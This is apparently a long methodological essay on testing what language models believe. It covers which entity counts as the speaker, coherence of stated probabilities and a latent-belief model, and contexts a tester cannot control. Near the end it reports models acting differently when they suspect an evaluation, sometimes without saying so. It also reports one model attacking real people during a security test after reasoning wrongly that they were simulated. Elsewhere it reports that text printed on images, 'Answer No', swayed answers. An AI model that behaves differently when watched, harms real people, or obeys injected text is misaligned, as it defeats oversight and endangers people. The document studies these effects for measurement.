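In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the trained model, the fixed set of weights that the company runs for everyone. Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, which leaves open whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the reasons for looking beyond the model. Its weights do not change during a conversation, and they produce such different behaviour in different conversations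 that no coherent set of views fits them. The hardware does not fit either, because one conversation can move between servers and one server can handle many conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's comparison of the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world.

Chalmers calls the speaker a *thread*, which continues even if the service switches models partway through, as long as the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree with him about such switches. While a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results that its later steps use. A different model cannot use them and has to build its own from the transcript. They cite an experiment in which Claude, writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", had chosen "rabbit" before it began the line. A model that took over after the first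 two words would receive those words without the plan. So Beckmann and Butlin favour the *virtual instance*, one model running on one conversation, over the thread. Another reason to keep the two models' answers about the red cup separate is that the new model may resize the photograph differently and so receive a different stimulus.

They then propose two more candidates, based on personas. A persona, in their sense, is a stable, recurring profile of traits, values and beliefs, such as the helpful assistant that training is meant to produce. On the *instance-persona* view, the speaker is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the *model-persona* view, the speaker is the machinery in the model that produces a given persona in every conversation where it appears. Beckmann and Butlin consider these two and the virtual instance the strongest candidates and do not choose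 between them.

Part of their evidence is a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B. They used a conversation in which the model had drifted from its assistant persona into claiming to be conscious. When asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then edited the stored results from its earlier turns, pushing them back towards the assistant persona without changing the words, and the model called itself a "language model" all ten times. The new persona therefore seems to persist partly through these stored results, though they tested only one model in one conversation.

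A model can play a character without changing persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. They also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the representation of a claim as true or false did vary with the persona. If this holds up, the butler is probably the assistant playing a role, with its verdict on the cup unchanged, but a real change of persona could change the verdict.

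Taken literally, the views have very different consequences for pooling:

| View | One speaker is | Answers that come from one speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model | All of them, in every conversation |
| Thread | One conversation | Those in that conversation, even after a change of model |
| Virtual instance | One conversation with one model | Those in that conversation, up to any change of model |
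| Instance-persona | A stretch of conversation with one persona | Those in that stretch |
| Model-persona | One persona of one model | Those from every conversation where that persona is active |

The usual method is to ask the question in 30 new conversations. On the thread, virtual-instance and instance-persona views, each conversation has its own speaker, but the answers can still be pooled. Conversations with the same model, photograph and wording start from the same probabilities, so their answers are samples of one disposition, however many speakers there are. Asking one speaker 30 times would be worse, because each answer would influence the next. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) makes a related distinction, noting that controlling a recurring disposition does not amount to finding one persisting subject. To measure a disposition late in a long conversation, the tester can send the same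 history 30 times and sample only the next reply.

The choice of speaker matters more when answers conflict. MASK elicits the belief in one conversation and the pressured statement in another. On the thread, virtual-instance and instance-persona views, these come from different speakers, so a contradiction between them is not a lie. Ren and colleagues' follow-up question to GPT-4o avoids this problem, at least on the thread and virtual-instance views, because they asked it in the same conversation as the statement.

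Having the same speaker is not enough to justify pooling answers either. On the model-persona view, the butler and the assistant may well be the same speaker, but the tester should still report their yes-rates separately, as 10% and 100%. The butler's lines are part of a performance, so averaging them with sincere answers would not measure what anyone asserts about the table.

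## Whether answers fit together as one degree of belief

Asking a model "Is there a red cup on the table?" thirty times can show whether its answer is stable, but not whether that answer fits with its other answers. A model that consistently answers yes might also agree that the table is bare, put the probability of a red cup at 30%, and turn down an even bet that there is one. If its answers fit together, a tester may be able to predict all of them from a single number, the model's degree of belief that there is a red cup.

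### Answers that cannot all be right

Logic alone connects many claims about the table. A model that answers yes to "There is a red cup" should answer no to "There is no red cup" (negation) and yes to "There is a cup" (entailment). If it also answers yes to "There is a plate", it should answer yes to "There is a red cup and a plate" (conjunction). The entailment holds in only one direction, so a model can coherently answer yes to "There is a cup" and "can't tell" to "There is a red cup", as it might in poor light.

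The conjunction rule is too strict for long lists, which probabilities handle better than verdicts do. Suppose a photograph shows 20 small objects and a model is 95% sure what each one is. It can reasonably say yes to each identification. But if its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%, so it should not say yes to the claim that joins them.

Stated probabilities are coherent if they could all belong to one probability distribution. The probability of a cup is the probability of a red cup plus the probability of a cup but no red one, so "red cup" can never be more probable than "cup". Suppose a model gives "cup" 70% and "red cup" 80%, and will trade at those prices. A bettor buys from it, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a cup, and sells it, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a red cup. The bettor starts 10 cents ahead and cannot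 lose:

| On the table | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cup | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| A cup, but no red one | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| A red cup | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this theorem into a measure of incoherence, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked:

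ℓ(p) = max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

Here p_i is the stated probability of claim i, b_i is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and M_ij is 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 if not. For the cup, the guaranteed 10 cents on $2 of stakes gives 0.05. This is also how far the stated probabilities are from coherence, since the smallest change that would make them coherent is moving both to 75%, a change of five points each.

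Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. In one very incoherent set of answers, a model gave 40.00% to one range, 38.33% to the next and 81.67% to the two combined, although the first two add up to 78.33%. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A value of 0.199 means at least one stated probability must change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Accuracy varied far less between models, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

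Each question was asked in a new session, at temperature 1 where the model allowed it, so some of this incoherence must be sampling noise. A model whose reported probabilities scatter around 75% for both "cup" and "red cup" will often rate "red cup" as more likely than "cup" by chance. Noise alone does not easily explain why adding irrelevant details to the prompt could raise incoherence tenfold.

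*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models often broke the rule about "cup" and "red cup", among others, when each question had its own conversation, but that stronger models were mostly coherent when all the questions were in one conversation. However, earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones, so separate conversations are a better test of whether the answers come from a common state.

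Exact coherence is too strict a standard for language models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated beliefs from models' internal states and checked them against four coherence inequalities. No model met all four in more than 0.206% of cases on any subject, so the paper measures distance from coherence instead.

Coherence is also too weak on its own to identify beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A model would be perfectly coherent if, for every table, it gave 100% probability to the table having a red cup on it and 0% to the table being bare. *Are language models rational?* (2024) casts doubt on whether it makes sense to ask how strongly a language model believes something, because its probabilities are for tokens. One way to approach that doubt is to look for a number that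 functions as a degree of belief should.

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity, z, that each answer reflects imperfectly. z lies between 0 and 1 and has a separate value for every case the model considers. For the red cup, a case would be one photograph, and z would be the model's degree of belief that the photograph shows a red cup.

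Their cases come from three domains, with 500 in each: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science survey produced the higher average response. For every case they collected 16 answers, each to a separate prompt:

- one probability between 0 and 1
- one rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one choice among five ranges of probability
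- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated probability threshold
- four bets with stated payoffs
- four decisions with stated costs for the two kinds of error

The last three groups present the same choices in different words. Suppose a bet gains r points if there is a red cup and loses one point if there is not. Its expected value is zr − (1 − z), which is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1). At r = 2, the model should accept if z is above one third. The threshold is the same if missing a red cup is twice as bad as reporting one that isn't there. Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

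One of the statistical model's two main assumptions is that the answers are independent given z. If a tester knew z for a photograph, learning that the language model had accepted a bet on the cup would not help them predict its rating or its next bet.

The other assumption is that answers depend on z in a simple way. For a decision j, where a_j = 1 means acting (accepting the bet, screening the patient),

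logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0

The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Because β_j is positive, a higher z always makes acting more likely. The model is as likely to act as not when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

threshold = logit⁻¹(−α_j / β_j)

If α = 1.4 and β = 2, the threshold is logit⁻¹(−0.7), or about 0.33, which is almost exactly right for a bet at r = 2. At z = 0.6 the odds are 1.5, so logit(z) is 0.405, the right-hand side is 1.4 + 0.81 = 2.21, and the model accepts with a probability of about 0.90. At z = 0.2 it accepts about 20% of the time, although the bet then loses 0.4 points on average. The threshold is in the right place, but acceptance doesn't fall off sharply below it. With α = 7 and β = 10, the threshold would be the same, but the model would accept at z = 0.2 only about once in a thousand times.

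Stated probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1:

stated probability | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The average report is z, which puts the hidden number on an ordinary probability scale. A larger φ means less scatter. At z = 0.6 and φ = 20, reports would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The scatter is widest near 50% and narrows towards 0 and 100%. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) had reported this pattern in both language models and people.

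Smolin and Wilder estimate α, β, φ and the overall spread of z from training cases. For a new case, they infer z from some answers and use it to predict the rest. Suppose z for a photograph is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and two bets both have α = 1.4 and β = 2. Before the model responds to either bet, the chance that it accepts the second is 59%. If it accepts the first, the probability that z is 0.8 rises to 83%, and the predicted chance that it accepts the second rises to 85%.

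### How well the number predicts

The main test measured how well answers to the three probability questions predicted the 13 decisions, and how well the decisions predicted those answers. The score is the *concordance index*, which extends AUROC (the chance of ranking two cases correctly) to ratings and probabilities, so guessing still gives 0.5. The most capable of the nine models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

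In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model to two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and error costs) and predicted the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, or did both at once. They used one α and one β throughout, and replaced logit(z) with logit(z) − logit(τ), where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. Predictions stayed accurate for the best models but became markedly worse for weaker ones. This is stronger evidence than the main test, because a program that had only learned the typical outcome for each prompt would have no basis for predicting the held-out cases.

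They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and letting the curves bend more freely. Neither change improved the predictions.

For the best models, a tester hardly needs all 16 answers, because a single stated probability gave over 90% of their combined predictive performance above chance. If all 16 answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. The stated probability was a poorer guide in weaker models.

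Weaker models' thresholds also changed with the framing. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. A model that puts the probability of a red cup at 60% but declines a bet at 2 to 1 can still be acting on its degree of belief, despite the apparent contradiction. If it reliably accepts such bets whenever its probability is above 70%, it has a threshold that the tester can learn. Smolin and Wilder note that the reluctance to bet could be risk aversion. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

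### Different reasoning, different number

All 16 prompts told the model to reason before answering, so each answer followed a separate line of reasoning. To find out how much that matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without giving a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each passage.

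Typically, about half the variance in the answers about one case came from differences between the passages of reasoning the model wrote before answering. If the stated probabilities for one photograph had a standard deviation of 10 points, the reasoning and the later random draws would each contribute about 7 points (the squares add up to about 100). In a second experiment, the model gave all 16 answers after each passage. Answers predicted one another better when they followed the same passage, but answers that followed different passages about the same case were still useful predictors.

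In the red cup example, a model might conclude, after reasoning, "probably a cup" in one conversation and "probably a jar" in another, and then bet accordingly in each. Pooling the conversations gives the model's average tendency. Someone who wants to predict what it will do next in one conversation should ask it there, after it has reasoned. This is also some reason to treat each conversation as its own speaker.

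### When words and choices come apart

Several experiments seem to contradict this. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has taken from the evidence, the decision should not help to predict who is ill among patients with the same stated probability. The decision did help in all 16 combinations of four medical tasks and four model settings. Adding it to the stated probability cut prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

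But a noisy report would produce the same result. Suppose a model's z is 0.6 for one photograph and 0.8 for another, and by chance its report is 70% for both. It will bet on the second more often, and the second is more likely to contain a cup, so the bet carries information that the report doesn't. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check with z inferred from all 16 answers. For capable models, the decision added little information beyond z, on average less than 5% in relative terms. Their check is somewhat lenient, since the decision under test was one of the 16 answers. Still, the two results are compatible, and both support using several answers rather than one.

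Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report results that are harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, they asked seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events and then had them bet at market odds. Every model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated probabilities in a majority of cases. Yet when given two different goals, the models bet on the same side in roughly 85% to 90% of cases. They were also able to bet correctly, since all but one chose the right side every time when betting on a fair coin.

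The market price could explain part of the mismatch, because the models saw it only when they bet, and a sensible forecaster might treat it as evidence and move towards it. But moving part of the way from 70% towards a market price of 45% would still favour a bet on yes. The wording of the prompts may matter more. The prompt that Pal and colleagues print for real events contains one worked example, a bet on yes, while the one for coins has an example of each side. A model that copied the yes example would make the same bet across goals, even when that bet went against its stated probability.

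The scoring differs too. Pal and colleagues compare the stated number directly with the price, whereas Smolin and Wilder allow a separate threshold for each kind of decision, so a model that accepts only bets with unusually good odds fails the first test but can pass the second. The two studies also tested different generations of models. Running both tests on the same models would show how much each of these differences contributes.

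Small recent models also fail, so age is not the whole explanation. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 12 billion parameters. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning payoffs also shifted the stated probability well beyond sampling noise, although the evidence was unchanged. These results agree with the poor scores of weak models in Smolin and Wilder.

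The latent model does not test belief updating. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule when given new evidence. Some ways of having a model take in the evidence came close to the rule, while others followed a heuristic that often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong, so applying the rule faithfully to those assumptions does not help. Pal and colleagues also found large departures from Bayes' rule on diabetes diagnoses.

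A model can fail these tests of probability and still have a useful z. For example, a model might report the square root of its degree of belief. If it is 25% confident that there is a red cup and 75% confident that there isn't, it states 50% and 87%. These add up to 137%, so a bettor could profit from it indefinitely. But taking the square root keeps the cases in the same order, so a tester who has learned the model's thresholds could still predict its decisions accurately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues likewise found that models whose decisions closely matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily do well on a rule of probability theory.

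### A bias can look like a belief

The model has to infer the state of the patient's kidneys, the werewolf's identity and the survey result, but it can see a red cup in plain view. If the photographs are clear and the model's vision is good, z will be near 0 or 1 every time, and predicting a bet from a stated probability will be easy and uninformative. The method needs scenes that leave some doubt, such as those with blurred or half-hidden cups.

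More seriously, a good score shows that the answers share a source, but not what that source is. A model that guesses from the room would call a red cup likely and accept the bets in every kitchen, and call it unlikely and refuse them in every operating theatre. One number per photograph would predict all 16 answers almost perfectly, even though it didn't depend on whether the photograph showed a red cup. A bias that is the same for every photograph is less of a problem for ranking cases, because it shows up in α or in the stated probabilities, but it can still make z too high or too low. The stated probabilities set the scale for z, so a model that overstates all of them gets a z that is too high.

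The same fit can arise in two other ways. First, some of the prompts tell the model to act if the probability is above 20%, and a model that reasons first may estimate a probability and compare it with that threshold. Its decision and its stated probability then come from the same calculation, done twice. The plain decision and the bets are better evidence because they don't mention a probability. Second, training can produce coherence. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained their models to repeat their own earlier probabilities and act on them, which taught the models nothing new about the patients or students in the examples. After this training, the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases of a familiar kind.

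Nor can z separate ignorance from vagueness, since a value of 0.5 could come from either the half-hidden cup or the orange-red one.

### A proposal for the red cup

The latent model, combined with the reversal test, could also apply to claims about a visible scene. This design is a proposal, not a completed experiment.

The tester sets up 25 arrangements of objects and photographs each one in a kitchen and in an operating theatre, with and without a red cup, at five levels of blur. This gives 20 versions of each arrangement, or 500 photographs in total. All 20 versions go into either the training set or the test set, so that the statistical model can't score well by recognising a near-copy. The tester uses the photographer's record to settle the bets, including those on photographs too blurred for anyone to judge. The tester leaves out orange-red cups unless the bet is about something checkable,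 such as whether most of a panel would call the cup red.

Each photograph gets 16 questions, each in a new conversation: one stated probability, one rating, a polarity pair, and 12 bets and decisions. The thresholds should lie on both sides of 50%, say at 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%, because those in the original experiment never exceeded 33.3%. In half of the 12, "yes" should mean acting as if there were no red cup. The equation for a yes then becomes

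logit Pr(yes) = α_j + s_j β_j logit(z)

where s_j is 1 if "yes" favours the cup and −1 if it favours its absence. As with the polarity pairs described earlier, comparing α_j between the two halves separates a liking for the word "yes" from a low threshold for believing in cups.

The tester first infers z from some answers and checks whether it predicts the others better than a table of averages for each combination of room, cup and blur. If it doesn't, the answers may reflect only those broad conditions, and z adds nothing about how the model judged the particular photograph.

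Then comes the check that the original method lacks, which is whether z follows the cup. With invented values, two models that are equally coherent might come out like this:

| Photograph | z, model that looks | z, model that guesses from the room |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, clear, red cup | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Kitchen, clear, no cup | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Operating theatre, clear, red cup | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Operating theatre, clear, no cup | 0.01 | 0.05 |
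| Kitchen, heavily blurred, red cup | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Operating theatre, heavily blurred, red cup | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Asking the same questions about "a cup" gives a second z for each photograph. This second z should never be much lower than the z for "a red cup".

Sampling noise needs its own allowance. To see whether a bet changes the stated probability, the tester can compare the average of five reports made without a bet with one report made alongside it. Even if the bet has no effect, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues show that the average gap will be about

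√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

where σ_A and σ_C are the standard deviations of single reports without and with the bet. If both are 10 points, the expected gap is 8.7 points, and only a larger one suggests that the stakes affected what the model said about the cup.

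## When the context cannot be controlled or fully specified

The proposed red cup experiment fixes 500 photographs and the wording of 16 questions. A tester who sends them to a commercial service still controls only part of the context, because the company may add its own instructions, shrink the photographs or replace the model during the experiment. A tester can avoid those problems by running an open model on their own computer, but can still try only a tiny share of the conversations in which somebody might ask about a red cup.

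### Why nobody can test every context

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts, and recent context windows hold up to a million tokens. Most of those texts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

The claim that a model says yes in every context would be false. "Answer no to every question from now on" will turn most models' yes into a no, and some remarks should change the answer, such as the photographer's remark that the red object is a candle holder. So the tester has to limit the claim to contexts that are irrelevant to whether there is a red cup, and someone has to decide which contexts those are. A remark about late trains is clearly irrelevant, but "I took this at sunset" is harder to classify because warm light can make a pink cup look red.

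As with paraphrases, people have to list the irrelevant changes before the test rather than infer them from the model's own answers. Someone who disagrees with the list can reasonably reject the result.

The question also leaves some things for the context to settle, such as whether a red mug is a cup and whether a picture of a red cup on a cereal packet counts. A model listing a kitchen's contents for an insurer might count the mug, and one choosing crockery for a tea party might not, although both would describe the photograph in the same way. The tester can add a definition, but the definition will be ambiguous in places too, and few users include definitions in their questions. It is simpler to choose a photograph for which every sensible reading of the question has the same answer.

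### Where the stimulus ends

Suppose the photograph comes with the caption "Our table after we cleared it", and the caption changes the model's answer from yes to no. Before scoring the answer, the tester has to decide whether the caption is part of the stimulus. If the stimulus is the photograph alone, the caption is context, and the "no" counts against the model's stability. If the stimulus includes the caption, it contains conflicting evidence, and the "no" is the model's judgment of that evidence. Quine's modulus sets a similar boundary by limiting how much experience counts as present.

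An image can contain context as well as the stimulus being tested. When Rosenfeld and colleagues printed "Answer 'No'" on photographs, accuracy fell from 73% to 52% on questions whose right answer was yes, and rose from 81% to 92% on those whose right answer was no. The printed words are inside the image, but they are an instruction and not part of the scene. A tester could exclude words added later by defining the stimulus as whatever the camera recorded. When a scene is described in text, nothing visibly separates the description from the text around it, so the tester should mark where the description starts and stops.

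### What an outside tester cannot see or fix

The company that runs a consumer chatbot writes the system prompt and can change it at any time. A tester who uses the programming interface can usually write a system prompt and keep it fixed, but the result then applies to the model under the tester's prompt, and the chatbot's users have a different one.

Stored memory causes a different problem because ChatGPT and some other chatbots keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A new conversation then no longer works as Quine's blindfold. For example, a note left by the first 29 questions about a red cup could affect the answer to the thirtieth. The nearest measurements come from Geng and colleagues' reading runs, in which 7% to 27% of stated political beliefs changed, including changes due to chance. These figures are only a loose guide, since stored notes are much shorter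 than the material in those runs but are about the user. A tester should turn memory off, or compare answers from an account with no notes and one whose notes mention a collection of red cups.

A model's name doesn't always identify the model that replies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards on Fable 5 pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Fable 5.2, in which Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. If 5% of the replies in a test came from another model, they could move the yes-rate by at most five percentage points. Photographs of kitchens should rarely trigger these safeguards, but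 photographs of laboratory benches might do so often.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards, so a difference between their answers need not come from different weights.

One model name can also cover successive versions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when Anthropic released the model. The findings date from 23 September and concern an earlier snapshot, which METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". A verdict on the red cup from that snapshot would need rechecking on the released model. Some companies let customers request a dated version, which helps. Otherwise, the tester can test the same set of photographs at the start and end of the work, using ones that have always received consistent answers so that any change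 is unlikely to be due to chance. If an update changed the answers to 3% of such photographs, a set of 100 would include at least one change about 95% of the time.

Image resizing is the easiest of these problems to avoid, because a tester can send photographs that are already below the service's size limit. Even the slight shrinking that Rosenfeld and colleagues tried changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on *NaturalBench* and 16% on TextVQA, where the questions are about words in photographs and small details matter more.

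### Different answers at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, the same request often produces different replies. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

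The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Services process many users' requests together in batches, and the hardware groups its sums differently for different batch sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies this as the largest source of the variation. The hardware is otherwise consistent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. A run can therefore be fully determined by its batch, but the user cannot control which batch that is, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

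*The Unseen Variable*, an account of the laboratory's work, reports that one prompt, sent 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero, produced 80 different replies. When the software kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Eighty different texts may make fewer than 80 different claims, and rounding has few chances to change a one-word answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that last-digit differences can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across batch sizes and several types of graphics processor, and found that they varied negligibly when near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. So rounding might change a model's answer about a cup whose color is between red and orange, but should hardly ever change its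 direct answer about a clearly visible red cup.

A model that reasons before answering is more sensitive to rounding differences. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, such differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and eventually affect accuracy.

Like batching, caching can change a model's output for the same request. To save time, a server can store its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for other requests that begin the same way, such as 30 questions about the same photograph. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures the effect of this cache with a fixed seed, temperature zero and one request at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, runs that reused stored results differed from runs that recomputed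 them in 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits.

Those figures overstate the problem for the red cup, because each episode was a long task with software tools and took about ten requests. If every request had the same independent chance of starting a difference, that chance would be about 5% at 16 bits and 16% at four bits. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

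A tester who runs an open model can switch the cache off and, with some software, fix the order of addition. Few public services fix the order, because doing so slows them down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes deterministic operation as largely confined to debugging and verification. An outside tester therefore has to treat this variation as random, and can measure it by repeating the requests over different hours and days. Thirty requests sent within one minute may share the same server load and cache.

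### A change of task

A hidden system prompt often gives the model a task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the task can affect a model's answers. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The models answered either with no stated task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They reasoned briefly within that task and then chose. Each model answered 126,000 prompts.

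Trhlik and colleagues compared the tasks in pairs for each question and tested whether the model's choices differed by more than chance. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded prompts and different temperatures.

| What changed (Llama-3.3-70B) | Comparisons with a significant difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| The wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

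A test of this kind gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, so the temperature result is what one would expect if temperature had no effect. Three or more false alarms in 30 tests would occur about one time in five, so the evidence that wording mattered is weak, but the task clearly mattered. The percentages measure how often a difference was detectable rather than how large it was, and with enough repetitions even a tiny difference becomes detectable.

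These questions are about values and general knowledge, not perception, so the 37% can't be carried over to the red cup. "Better vibes" has no right answer, and the model gets no picture to check. Across all five models, answers to the factual questions, on democracy and life expectancy, were somewhat steadier, with significant differences in 31% of comparisons, against 40% for the subjective questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, with significant differences in 14 of its 20 comparisons on the factual questions and 19 of 40 on the subjective ones. So a factual subject does not guarantee stability across tasks. Testing whether a clear photograph would do so requires a new experiment, in which the model answers about the cup while it writes an insurance inventory, a letting advertisement or a vlog script.

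*LLMs Contain Multitudes* also shows that a prompt with no stated task is still a context. In that condition, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average across the five conditions, and the model's reasoning was more hedged than in any other condition. A bare question in an empty conversation is also one context among many, so asking it in 30 new conversations samples only that context.

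### When the model suspects a test

A test is itself a context. A bare photograph followed by "Answer 'yes', 'no' or 'can't tell'" looks like a test, and a model may respond differently if it treats the question as a test.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem for Claude Mythos 5.2 and accepts that a model's awareness of being tested affects how confident the company can be in the model's safety. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's own investigations found Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Cheema quotes the method and results from the system card, the technical report that accompanied the release. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states during automated audits, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more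 meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes what the model does. A tester who knows only how often a model suspects a test can't tell which way to adjust the result, because that depends on the model's error rates with and without suspicion. Suppose a model never gets the cup wrong when it suspects a test, but gets it wrong 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 43% of test conversations and 5% of ordinary ones, its error rate will be 5.7% in the test and 9.5% in ordinary use. Another model might make more errors when it suspects a trick picture, and so do worse in the test than in ordinary use.

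The 43% comes from audits of the model's conduct, so it is probably a poor guide to how often the model suspects that a question about a kitchen is a test. A model that thinks it is being tested also has less reason to change its answer about a cup than to behave well. But suspicion might still make it look more carefully. In *CounterCount*, warning models that some pictures were altered and telling them to count only what they saw made them more accurate.

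A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos 5 reports that awareness of evaluation was "not always verbalized". A model can also be wrong about what belongs to a test. During a security evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were simulated.

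A tester can put the same question into a realistic conversation, such as one with a user who is packing up a kitchen, and compare the yes-rate with that of the original version. In a third version, the tester can tell the model that the question is a test. If all three versions get the same verdict, the model's suspicion that it is being tested probably matters little for this claim, although the comparison can't show whether the model suspected that the realistic version was a test.

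### What sixty yeses show

Since nobody can test every context, the practical question is how often the answer changes in some population of contexts, such as the conversations that people have with a household assistant. In the reversal test, the tester changes the scene. Here the scene stays the same, and a *reversal* is any context in which the model does not give its usual yes to the photograph of the red cup. Let r be the share of contexts with a reversal. If the tester draws n contexts at random and independently, and asks once in each, then

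P(no reversals) = (1 − r)ⁿ

To find the largest r that the result leaves plausible, the tester sets this probability to 5% and solves for r:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 60 contexts and no reversals, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 contexts with no reversals, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. One reversal in 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

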